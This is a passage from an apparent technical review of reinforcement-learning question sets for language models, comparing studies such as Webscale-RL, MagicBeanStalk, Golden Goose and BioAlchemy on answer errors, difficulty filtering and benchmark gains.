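One result doesn't fit this distinction well. Zhu and Kang also trained with random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as the answers. A model would seldom produce the chosen number, so most of these answers should have been inactive and fairly harmless, but accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. This may be because the set had no sound questions to offset the rare accidental matches, so most updates would have reinforced a lucky guess. A single match in a group of 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

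Replacing the reference answer with the model's most common answer works better for mathematics than for facts from documents. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem and found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between were unreliable. The most common answer is less reliable when the document contains something the model doesn't know. If most rollouts say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the document correctly says Canberra, the replacement would introduce an error. It would also remove the main advantage of taking answers from documents, which is that they can correct the model.

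*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that verifier errors mainly slow learning as long as the rewards remain informative, which is similar to what Egashira and colleagues found. But a wrong reference answer gives the same wrong reward every time the question comes up.

A developer can also look for wrong answers before training. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, noticed errors in their answer keys. They had a strong open model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt every question, and accepted those for which it reached the stored answer. About 80% passed on the first attempt and another 8% within four more. The remaining 12% must include many of the wrong answers, but also sound questions that GPT-OSS-120B could not solve in five attempts. This kind of filter can therefore reject difficult questions, which other developers look for because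 they expect them to teach the most.

### Choosing questions by difficulty

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter and colleagues tested a simple way to find difficult questions. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer every question in their mixed training set and kept only those it got wrong. Then they trained one copy of the larger Qwen2.5-32B on the full set and another on the difficult questions. The copy trained on the difficult questions averaged 67.99% on seven tests, compared with 65.84% for the copy trained on the full set.

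The second copy scored higher on all seven tests, but half of the average gain came from AMC23, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. The average gain on the other six tests was 1.3 points. Akter and colleagues argue that a question the smaller model answers easily probably tests knowledge or shallow reasoning. But a question the model fails doesn't necessarily need deep reasoning, especially if it was written from a document. The model may never have come across the fact, or the reference answer may be wrong.

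Other developers test questions on the model they are about to train and keep the ones it gets right in some rollouts and wrong in others, which are called effective questions. About 70% of the 700,000 *Golden Goose* questions were effective for the heavily trained model, compared with only a quarter of its older questions. Lu and colleagues count more than 450,000 additional effective questions, 13 times as many as remained in the older set, though lucky guesses inflate the figures for the new questions.

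Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, continue this work with stronger models. They collected about 78,000 mathematics problems from public sets and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. It solved about 81% of them on every attempt and 6.3% on none, which left 12.2% effective. To test whether the other problems were useful, they drew a sample of 6,922 with the same mix of difficulties and trained one copy of the model on the whole sample and another on only its 862 effective problems. The second copy did better.

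They argue that a problem's usefulness depends on the model and on the rollout budget, by which they mainly mean how many tokens each response may use. For 32.3% of the problems in one set, replacing GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b changed whether the model solved them always, sometimes or never. On the same set, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share that gpt-oss-120b never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of the failures at the lower limit were therefore responses that ran out of tokens.

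The number of rollouts also matters, because a model can fail every attempt at a problem it sometimes solves. Even with 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing them all. When Lu, Kumar and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b eight new attempts at about 1,250 problems it had not solved in eight earlier attempts, it solved 9.5% of them at least once. A developer should therefore not assume that a problem is beyond the model after eight failures, and should repeat the measurement as the model improves.

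### Building new problems from unsolved ones

Filtering can only select from problems that already exist, and keeping the effective ones discards the hardest. MagicBeanStalk uses those hard problems as patterns for new ones. It works in five steps:

1. Several strong models attempt a hard problem until one reaches the reference answer. If none does, the method discards the problem.
2. A strong model breaks the problem into two or three easier ones. The method keeps them only if seeing their solutions helps some weaker model solve the original more often. It may break the easier problems down again in the same way.
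3. A strong model writes harder variations of the easiest problems.
4. It combines these variations into larger problems, following the structure of the original, until it has a complete new problem.
5. The model to be trained attempts the new problem eight times. The problem stays if between one and seven attempts succeed and at least one correct response finishes within the token limit.

One test of the idea behind the second step used 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in every attempt. When each problem was preceded by an easier one with its solution, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%. Many problems that a model never solves are therefore only slightly too hard for it.

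The simpler alternative is to show a strong model the hard problem with its solution and ask for variations. The variations often changed little except the numbers or the setting. This method produced at least one usable new problem for 43.8% of the hard problems, compared with 74.7% for MagicBeanStalk on the same set.

Lu, Kumar and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-120b on each set, with responses limited to 16,000 tokens:

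| Training data | Average on eight mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.2% |
| All 78,000 problems | 62.3% |
| Golden Goose questions | 63.1% |
| Simple variations, effective ones only | 66.8% |
| Effective problems from the 78,000 | 67.0% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.8% |

Of the 8.6 points gained, 5.8 came from selecting the effective problems and 2.8 from the new problems. The comparison with Golden Goose is not fair, because Lu, Kumar and colleagues used its published questions without selecting those effective for this model. The sets also differed in size. In a separate experiment with equal amounts of data from the same originals, the average on four tests was 65.3 for the originals, 63.9 for simple variations and 69.2 for MagicBeanStalk. The MagicBeanStalk problems also raised the score of another model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from 72.4% to 77.9%, although they had not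 been selected for that model.

Part of the gain comes from learning to finish within the token limit. When allowed 32,000 tokens per response, the starting model reached 75.9%. The MagicBeanStalk version was only 1.5 points ahead, and the version trained on effective problems from the original pool was 3.9 points behind. But shorter responses don't explain the whole gain, because on a harder set of 47 competition problems, the MagicBeanStalk version scored 27.1% at 32,000 tokens, compared with 16.2% for the starting model.

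The new problems also have some wrong reference answers, because the answers come from language models. Three strong models checked a sample of 150 mathematics problems, and all three rejected the reference answer for 8% of them. At least two of the three confirmed the answer for only 80%. Some of the disputed answers may be correct, since the three models can also get hard problems wrong.

### Why the hardest questions contain the most errors

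The search for difficult questions conflicts with the search for wrong answers because a model fails both kinds. Take 10,000 question-answer pairs, of which 5% have a wrong reference answer. Suppose that in its eight rollouts the model never solves 20% of the sound pairs and never matches 90% of the wrong answers:

| | Sound pairs | Wrong pairs | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never matched | 1,900 | 450 | 2,350 | 19% |
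| Matched at least once | 7,600 | 50 | 7,650 | 0.7% |
| All pairs | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |

Dropping the 2,350 unsolved pairs removes nine tenths of the wrong answers but also every sound question that is hard for this model. Keeping only the unsolved pairs raises the share of wrong answers from 5% to 19%. Akter and colleagues used a filter of this kind, keeping only the questions that a smaller model failed.

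The share grows as the model that does the filtering gets better. The stronger model solves more of the sound questions, but it has no reason to match more of the wrong answers. If it still never matches 90% of them, the result is:

| Sound pairs the model never solves | Unsolved pairs | Share of unsolved pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,200 | 9% |
| 20% | 2,350 | 19% |
| 5% | 925 | 49% |

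Nearly half of the questions that appear hardest for the strongest model in the table have wrong answers. A developer who uses a strong model to find difficult questions will collect many errors unless something else checks the answers.

How much these errors matter depends on which model trains on them. For the model that did the filtering, the 450 unmatched wrong answers produce no updates and waste 3,600 rollouts in each pass through the data. A different model may produce some of those answers, which would then lead to updates. This can happen when a small model selects questions for a large one, as in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, or as the model being trained changes.

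Dropping the unsolved pairs leaves the 50 wrong answers that the model sometimes matches. There are few of them, but this active kind did the most harm in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Filtering by difficulty can't find them because their rollouts look like those of good questions.

It therefore makes sense to check the answers before choosing questions by difficulty, and to re-examine the unsolved pairs instead of keeping or dropping them all. A stronger model can attempt these questions without the document. Checking the answers against the document again would not help much, because the document may be the source of the error. Suppose the stronger model reaches the reference answer for half of the 1,900 sound pairs and 5% of the 450 wrong ones. Keeping only the pairs it matches would retain 950 hard questions and about 22 errors, so about 2% of the retained pairs would be wrong.

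Using several models would save more problems. In the MagicBeanStalk experiment, at least one of five strong models reached the reference answer to each of the 98 hard problems, but the best model solved only 59 in a single attempt. A developer who relied on that attempt would have thrown away 39 problems that another model could solve. If the models agree on an answer that differs from the reference, a person can check it against an independent source, which might show that the document was out of date or that the question has two correct answers.

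## Results on general and mathematical benchmarks

All four teams report that training on their question sets raised benchmark scores. They used different baselines, such as more pretraining, other mixtures of questions or the untrained model, and the choice of baseline limits how much of a gain can be credited to the questions.

### Webscale-RL against more pretraining

Cen and colleagues warmed up Qwen2.5-3B on the 10,000 explanations by GPT-4.1, then trained it with GRPO on 150,000 of their 1.2 million questions. For comparison, they continued pretraining the same base model on about a million documents, including the source documents for the questions, and then trained it on the same explanations. They trained three more comparison models on improved versions of the documents. The best of these used Generative Data Refinement (GDR), in which GPT-4.1 cut uninformative passages and discarded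 poor documents.

| Test | Untrained 3B | Continual pretraining | GDR | Webscale-RL | Untrained 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 37.8 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| BIG-Bench (varied language and reasoning tasks) | 41.2 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 48.3 | 58.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| MATH-500 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
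| MBPP (short Python programs) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 63.4 |
| EvalPlus (average over MBPP and HumanEval, another set of Python problems, each with ordinary and stricter tests) | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 62.2 |
| Average | 47.6 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 58.2 |

More than half of the 3.4-point lead over GDR comes from MATH-500. On the other six tests, the lead averages 1.6 points. The coding scores hardly changed, which Cen and colleagues attribute to the small share of code in their source text. The gain on GPQA-Diamond means little, because every 3-billion-parameter model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

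The rise on MATH-500 may come mostly from the mathematics questions in the training data. About 200,000 of the 1.2 million questions came from mathematics collections, so a random sample of 150,000 would include about 25,000 of them. Cen and colleagues did not train a model without these questions, so it is unclear how much the questions from encyclopedia articles and ordinary web pages contributed.

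The experiment shows that reinforcement learning on questions written from text can teach a model more than training it to predict that text. No copy of the model was trained to imitate answers to the same questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was necessary. It also didn't include a copy trained by reinforcement learning on an existing question set. The appendix contains settings and prompts but no scores for either comparison.

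The table also has no row for the warm-up alone, but this omission matters less. Continual pretraining on 100 million tokens, followed by the same 10,000 explanations, left the average about the same as the untrained model's. The explanations therefore added little by themselves, unless the extra pretraining did harm that they then repaired.

### The claim of 100 times fewer tokens

In both the original paper and the conference version, Cen and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning matches continual pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. The figure comes from MMLU-Pro, where reinforcement learning on about 10 million tokens did as well as continual pretraining on about 1 billion. For reinforcement learning, they counted only the tokens in the source documents from which GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and left out those used to write the questions, generate the rollouts and judge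 the answers.

With 100 million source tokens, reinforcement learning raised the average by 4.4 points, almost exactly the gain in the main experiment, so this was probably the run with 150,000 questions. The 10 million tokens would then correspond to about 15,000 questions. At 16 rollouts per question, a rough estimate is that the model wrote 240,000 rollouts, each up to 2,560 tokens long.

| Tokens counted for reinforcement learning | Total | Continual pretraining used |
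|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 10 million | 100 times as many |
| Rollouts, if they averaged 500 tokens | 120 million | 8 times as many |
| Rollouts, if all reached the limit | 614 million | 1.6 times as many |

A rollout token also takes more compute than a pretraining token, because the model has to generate it before training on it, and the judge adds more.

Counting source tokens makes sense when documents are scarce, as they might be for a company with only a few technical manuals. Ordinary web text is plentiful, so a developer using it will care more about computation.

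The token ratio is also large because continual pretraining helped only a little. It raised MMLU-Pro by just 2.1 points in the main experiment, probably because the model had already seen a lot of web text. When one method hardly improves with more data, even a small lead for the other produces a very large ratio. The final scores are a better measure of the difference between the two methods.

### Would imitation have done as well?

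Two later studies, both using Qwen3-4B-Base, supply some of the missing comparisons. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the Webscale-RL questions to train one copy by reinforcement learning and another by SFT on responses written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They also compared results for the General-Reasoner questions.

| Questions and training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH | MATH-500 |
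|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 8.1 | – |
| Webscale-RL, reinforcement learning | 55.4 | 34.0 | 30.9 | 10.1 | 81.6 |
| Webscale-RL, SFT | 60.7 | 39.2 | 37.3 | 13.4 | 87.5 |
| Webscale-RL, SFT then reinforcement learning | 60.3 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 15.7 | 88.1 |
| General-Reasoner, reinforcement learning | 62.8 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 80.6 |
| General-Reasoner, SFT | 68.6 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 82.6 |

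SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, and BBEH is a set of reasoning tasks designed to be hard for the best models.

SFT beat reinforcement learning on every test, but it had a good teacher. Hu and colleagues describe the teacher as moderately capable because it is no larger than the student, but Alibaba had already trained it extensively, and Lu and colleagues measured 60.26% on GPQA-Diamond for what appears to be the same model. The copy of the student trained by reinforcement learning had to find successful reasoning by itself. The result therefore shows that imitation is more efficient when a good teacher is available.

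Reinforcement learning improved results further after SFT. Hu and colleagues had a language model rate the questions by how much reasoning they required, then used the easier ones for SFT and the harder ones for reinforcement learning. On the Webscale-RL questions, this raised the average over the four general tests from 37.7 to 39.6. On the General-Reasoner questions, a second stage of reinforcement learning on the harder questions gave an average of 43.8, compared with 41.4 for a second stage of SFT on the same questions.

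The reinforcement learning scores for General-Reasoner are identical to those that Ma and colleagues published for their own model, so Hu and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the training. These scores are much higher than Webscale-RL's, but the difference may therefore not be due to the questions. The two SFT rows are easier to compare because the same teacher wrote the responses. In those rows, General-Reasoner's human-written questions led to a better score on MMLU-Pro, and the machine-written questions led to a better score on MATH-500.

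In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) had language models use documents to write questions and rubrics (weighted lists of criteria for a good response). A judge model scored each rollout against the rubric. They compared this method with continual pretraining on the documents, SFT on the reference answers, and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, following the Webscale-RL method.

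| Training | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | 46.0 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Right-or-wrong rewards | 49.5 | 35.6 | 48.3 |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.6 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| Rubric rewards | 49.4 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards beat continual pretraining by 3.5 points, close to the 3.8 that Cen and colleagues found. Its average lead was less than a point, partly because it scored lower on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. Cen and colleagues, by contrast, observed that reinforcement learning substantially improved instruction following.

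SFT's lead over right-or-wrong rewards also comes from IFEval. On the other six tests, SFT averaged 50.3 and right-or-wrong rewards averaged 50.4. SFT may have done less well here than in *DeReason* because the model imitated reference answers instead of a strong model's full responses. Rubrics helped most with following instructions and answering health questions, and didn't help on MMLU-Pro.

### Mixing general questions with mathematics

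Akter and colleagues tested which kinds of questions improve which scores. They first trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B for 250 steps on each of six question sets. One of these was Syn-QA, their machine-written set of general multiple-choice questions.

| Training questions | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.20 | 45.00 | 48.30 | 44.75 |
| Syn-QA | 70.45 | 52.41 | 54.20 | 45.65 |
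| Natural Reasoning (open questions) | 68.89 | 31.33 | 68.60 | 44.82 |
| MMLU training questions | 69.76 | 38.50 | 22.00 | 34.78 |
| NuminaMath (public mathematics problems) | 72.94 | 52.05 | 76.20 | 53.06 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.30 | 31.64 | 78.40 | 45.04 |
| PersonaSkill-MATH (machine-written mathematics) | 53.99 | 28.08 | 77.20 | 41.51 |

Training on Syn-QA raised the average score by less than a point. Scores rose by 7.4 points on MMLU-Pro and 5.9 on MATH-500 but fell on four of the seven tests, including MMLU. Training on NuminaMath, which consists of mathematics problems, raised the MMLU-Pro score by almost as much, 7.1 points, so Syn-QA's gain on that test is weak evidence that the model learned from the questions' subject matter.

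Some of the drops are too large for lost knowledge to explain. Training for 250 steps on MMLU's multiple-choice questions cut the MATH-500 score by more than half. Training on the MATH problems, which have no answer options, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 13 points. The models had probably learned to write their answers in a form that didn't suit the other tests.

Akter and colleagues then trained copies on several blends. The table separates the two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AMC23, from the five general ones.

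| Blend | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.75 |
| General questions only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.30 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.82 |
| Each set in proportion to its size | 50.5 | 68.5 | 55.66 |
| Two mathematics questions to one general | 51.7 | 72.7 | 57.72 |
| Two general questions to one mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.12 |

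Training on mathematics questions alone worked better than training on general questions alone, even on the general tests, where it led by about 2 points. Akter and colleagues give this difference as 4.2%, which is relative to the lower score. They conclude that skills learned from mathematics transfer to other subjects. The best blend had two general questions for every mathematics question. Compared with mathematics alone, it scored 1.6 points higher on the general tests, 3.0 points lower on the mathematics tests, and 0.3 points higher overall.

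This lead is too small to show that the best blend is better than mathematics alone. The full collection contained about two general questions for every mathematics question, so the blend in proportion to size was almost the same as the best blend, with each question set's share differing by less than half a percentage point. Yet the two blends' average scores differed by 2.5 points, about eight times the best blend's lead over mathematics alone. Unless the training differed in some way that Akter and colleagues do not mention, chance can produce a difference that large between runs.

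Chance could also explain why the copy trained only on mathematics scored highest on the general tests. The answer format contributed too. When the copy trained on general questions had to give only the letter of an option, its average on those tests rose to 51.0, almost level with the mathematics copy. Training on general questions has a much larger disadvantage on the mathematics tests, more than 10 points, so leaving mathematics out will probably weaken a model's mathematical ability.

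The evidence that mixing general and mathematical questions shortens responses is better. On the general tests, correct responses averaged 385 tokens after training on the best mix and 639 after training on mathematics alone. On the mathematics tests, they averaged 622 tokens after training on the mix and 731 after mathematics alone. Response length varied more with the task after mixed training.

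About a third of the best blend came from Syn-QA, and the other general questions came from existing collections. Akter and colleagues did not train on the same blend without Syn-QA, so its contribution is unknown. Its contribution is also unknown for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 11.5 points with this blend.

### Mathematics alone in General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues also compared training on varied questions with training on mathematics alone. They first trained four base models on their full set of web questions. Each cell gives the score before and after training, and the last column is an average over seven mathematics tests.

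| Base model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 → 62.8 | 26.3 → 42.9 | 25.4 → 32.5 | 40.3 → 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 → 58.9 | 29.3 → 38.8 | 26.7 → 34.2 | 34.7 → 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.3 → 66.6 | 32.8 → 43.4 | 30.7 → 39.5 | 37.0 → 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.2 → 70.3 | 45.9 → 56.1 | 36.5 → 39.9 | 49.9 → 58.8 |

These gains look less exceptional next to Alibaba's instruction-trained versions of the same models. Alibaba's version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.0 on MMLU-Pro. Its version of Qwen3-14B scored 70.9, slightly more than General-Reasoner's. General-Reasoner had a clearer advantage on TheoremQA, where its Qwen3-14B model scored 54.4 and Alibaba's scored 42.4.

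To isolate the effect of varied subjects, Ma and colleagues trained two of the base models on only the mathematics questions from their set:

| Base model | Training questions | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | All subjects | 58.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics only | 56.9 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | All subjects | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
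| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics only | 64.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 48.6 |

Training on the mathematics questions alone produced more than four fifths of the gain on MMLU-Pro, but only about half of the gain on SuperGPQA. One reason may be that many MMLU-Pro questions require calculation. When trained on the full set of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 17 points in MMLU-Pro's chemistry section and 16.6 in mathematics, but 7.9 in history and 6.6 in law. Calculation doesn't explain everything, since Qwen3-4B gained more in philosophy than in mathematics.

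The evidence for mixing is stronger here than in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, because the varied set did better in all six comparisons on general tests. The individual differences are still uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 on GPQA-Diamond in the main results but 34.3 in this comparison, a gap three times the 1.5 points by which the varied questions beat the mathematics questions. Ma and colleagues collected questions that people had written, so the experiment does not show whether mixing helps when the questions are machine-written.

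### New questions for a model that has stopped improving

The three projects discussed so far started with base models, which often improve quickly under reinforcement learning. In *Golden Goose*, Lu and colleagues mainly tested whether new questions help a model that has stopped improving on older ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 333 steps on a collection of mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction-following tasks. They then trained one copy further on the same collection and another on a mixture of that collection and GooseReason-0.7M.

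| Training | Mathematics (six tests) | Coding (six tests) | GPQA-Diamond | Logic puzzles and similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 | 33.98 |
| 333 steps on older questions | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 | 80.10 |
| 156 more steps on older questions | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 | 81.06 |
| 270 more steps with GooseReason added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 | 81.28 |

The copy trained with GooseReason improved by about 2 points in mathematics, coding and science, while the other copy got worse in mathematics and science. But the GooseReason copy trained for 270 additional steps and the other for 156. The other copy's mathematics and science scores were already falling, so more steps would probably not have closed the gap, though they might have narrowed it.

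The puzzle scores hardly support Lu and colleagues' claim that the model learned to reason about tasks outside the new data, because the copy trained without GooseReason gained almost as much. The older collection included logic tasks, and training on it had already raised the puzzle score from 34 to 80.

A second experiment avoids unequal training. The heavily trained 1.5-billion-parameter model received another 1,100 GPU-hours of training, either on its older questions alone or on those questions plus GooseReason. A third version trained with equivalent computation on RLVE, a collection of programs that generate problems and adjust their difficulty to the model.

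| Additional training | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older questions | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| GooseReason added | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |

RLVE was very effective in mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.62 points. This supports using text as a source of science questions, since programs that generate problems are harder to write in science. In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model from its starting point for 200 steps. The copy trained with GooseReason scored higher after the same number of steps, so the new questions can also help before a model stops improving.

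New questions evidently help when a model has little left to learn from the old ones. The experiments don't show that machine-written questions are better than an equal number of new questions written by people. They also don't show that questions made from ordinary prose would work as well, because GooseReason was made from problems that already had solutions, including about 600,000 question-answer pairs from a mathematics forum and 650,000 from university textbooks. Lu and colleagues used raw web pages only for a separate set on cybersecurity.

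### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

The same model can score very differently when different teams test it. Akter and colleagues measured 48.3 on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 60.2 and Cen and colleagues 60.8. *Nemotron-CrossThink* reports a gain of 30.1 points on this test as one of its main results, but the gain would be about 18 points if measured from either of the other two baselines.

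The discrepancy is also large for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on mathematics. It scored 48.9 on MMLU-Pro in the tests by Akter and colleagues and 59.4 in those by Ma and colleagues. Differences in prompts and in how the test software finds the final answer can produce such gaps, so the table below compares scores only within each study.

| Training questions | Model | Comparison | Score with these questions | Score in the comparison | Main limitation |
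|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webscale-RL | Qwen2.5-3B | Continual pretraining on refined text | 52.1, average of seven tests | 48.7 | No SFT on the same questions, and no existing question set |
| Best CrossThink blend | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics questions only | 58.12, average of seven tests | 57.82 | A nearly identical blend scored 55.66 |
| GooseReason-0.7M with older questions | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Older questions only | 73.83 in mathematics, 66.79 on GPQA-Diamond | 70.36 and 62.87 | 270 additional steps against 156 |
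| General-Reasoner | Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics questions only | 66.6 on MMLU-Pro, 39.5 on SuperGPQA | 64.8 and 35.6 | People wrote the questions |

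## Question sets for specialist fields

Professionals in fields such as biology, law and computer security publish a great deal of text, but few people have turned it into questions with checkable answers. Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026), in *BioAlchemy*, found only about 29,000 to 53,000 biology questions in each of three large public science collections. Lu and colleagues found no public reinforcement-learning questions on cybersecurity. Puzzle-writing scripts don't help much in such subjects, so a generator that reads the field's own documents is especially useful. But these fields depend more on facts than mathematics does, so it is harder to tell whether a higher score reflects better reasoning.

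### Biology questions from research papers

Hsu and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory generated 345,000 questions from 77,700 research papers. About half of the questions came from journals of the American Society for Microbiology, and most of the others came from two open journals on genetics and computational biology.

A language model first rated each piece of a paper, so that the pipeline could avoid reference lists and copyright notices. The generator then wrote a multiple-choice question that opened with a sentence or two of context and did not refer to "the study" or "Figure 2". Another prompt produced questions with a short answer, such as a gene or a number, but most of the set is multiple-choice. A model also graded the finished questions.

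One example question is about simulations of virus strains competing in a patient who takes antiviral drugs irregularly. It asks which of seven options makes a strain more infectious but also makes the infected cell more likely to die before the viruses mature. A model that has never read the paper could choose the option "a longer immature phase" by reasoning that it gives the virus more time to multiply and the cell more time to die.

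#### Matching the topics of current research

Hsu and colleagues suspected that existing question sets covered the wrong parts of biology. Questions from textbooks, for example, were often about botany and zoology. As a target, they took 210,011 articles from 2020 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and counted how many belonged to each of 21 biology topics. They measured the mismatch by the total variation distance,

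$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{21} |p_j - q_j|$$

where p_j is the share of topic *j* in the question set and q_j is its share in PubMed. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two collections have no topic in common. It was 0.71 for the textbook questions and 0.48 for the biology questions in Nvidia's Nemotron science collection. The full BioAlchemy set was no better, at 0.52.

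Hsu and colleagues discarded questions to bring the set's mix of topics closer to PubMed's. If genetics makes up 50% of the set and 36% of PubMed, a question about genetics alone gets a removal score of 0.14, the excess for genetics. If ecology makes up 1% of the set and 3% of PubMed, a question about both topics gets 0.14 − 0.02λ, where 0.02 is the shortfall for ecology and λ determines how strongly the method protects underrepresented topics. The program removes the questions with the highest scores, recalculates the shares and repeats. The researchers stopped at a distance of 0.21 between the two mixes because the model that assigned the topics made many mistakes, which they estimated could account for any smaller difference. About 127,000 questions remained.

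The matched set has very few questions on rare topics, because PubMed had 95,179 articles on computational biology but only 12 on sociobiology. Hsu and colleagues therefore also tried smoothed targets, in which a topic with *n* articles gets a share proportional to n^α. The ratio between the largest and smallest topics is 7,932 to 1 with α = 1, 89 to 1 with α = 0.5, and 15 to 1 with α = 0.3. Developers of multilingual models use the same formula to keep common languages from crowding out rare ones.

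They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on 50,000 to 60,000 questions from each version. The untrained model averaged 33.70% on five biology tests.

| α | Questions available | Distance from PubMed | Average on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no smoothing) | 126,700 | 0.21 | 41.76% |
| 0.7 | 146,200 | 0.25 | 39.36% |
| 0.5 | 152,000 | 0.27 | 40.41% |
| 0.3 | 83,200 | 0.39 | 39.79% |

The copy trained on the closest match had the best average, but nearly all of its lead comes from the biology part of GPQA-Diamond, which has only 19 questions. That copy answered 12 correctly, and the copy trained with α = 0.5 answered 11. On the other four tests, each of the four copies averaged between 36.0% and 36.5%.

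Hsu and colleagues conclude that most of the learning comes from the initial matching, since training on the closest match raised the average by 8.06 points. But that gain is the effect of all the training, and they did not train a copy on a random sample of the unmatched questions to isolate the effect of matching. The target is also odd because it includes only 427 articles on neurobiology and 256 on cell biology in five years, far fewer than researchers publish on nerves and cells. PubMed's indexers evidently use these headings for only a small part of the relevant research, so a set that matches their labels may not match what biologists study.

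#### What the biology model gained

Hsu and colleagues trained their final model, BioAlchemist-8B, from Qwen3-8B on 150,000 questions from the α = 0.5 version, with five rollouts per question. They chose this version over the closest match because they wanted more data. They describe it as 1.83 times as large, but their counts give a ratio of 1.2. The table also includes reinforcement learning on the Nemotron questions, which language models wrote without using research papers.

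| Test | Untrained | Nemotron, 29,000 questions | BioAlchemy, 50,000 | BioAlchemist-8B, 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 42.69 | 44.44 | 45.83 | 46.20 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 8.42 | 20.42 | 18.73 | 22.32 |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning gene cloning) | 5.76 | 13.94 | 11.52 | 15.15 |
| PubMedQA (questions about an abstract) | 69.00 | 69.21 | 68.09 | 68.32 |
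| GPQA-Diamond, biology | 42.63 | 47.89 | 57.89 | 62.11 |
| Average | 33.70 | 39.18 | 40.41 | 42.82 |

The average rose by 9.12 percentage points, which the paper reports as 9.12%. More than two fifths of the rise comes from GPQA-Diamond, where the model answered fewer than four additional questions correctly. Most of the rest comes from SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios. All five tests are multiple choice, and a score of 8.42% on SeqQA is so low that the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training and testing both cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so BioAlchemist-8B may have learned mainly to finish within the limit and put its answer letter in the right place.

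Training on the Nemotron questions raised scores on SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios more than training on the 50,000 BioAlchemy questions did, which supports this explanation. Without GPQA-Diamond, the copy of the model trained on Nemotron questions would have the higher average, 37.0% against 36.0%. The evidence that research papers make better training material therefore depends on about two GPQA-Diamond questions. Scores on PubMedQA, which supplies the relevant abstract with each question, did not improve.

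### Security questions from web pages

Lu and colleagues built GooseReason-Cyber from text that other researchers had collected to pretrain Primus, a security model. Some of it came from Wikipedia, security companies and MITRE, an organization that catalogues methods of attack. The rest came from pages about security that a filter had picked out of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

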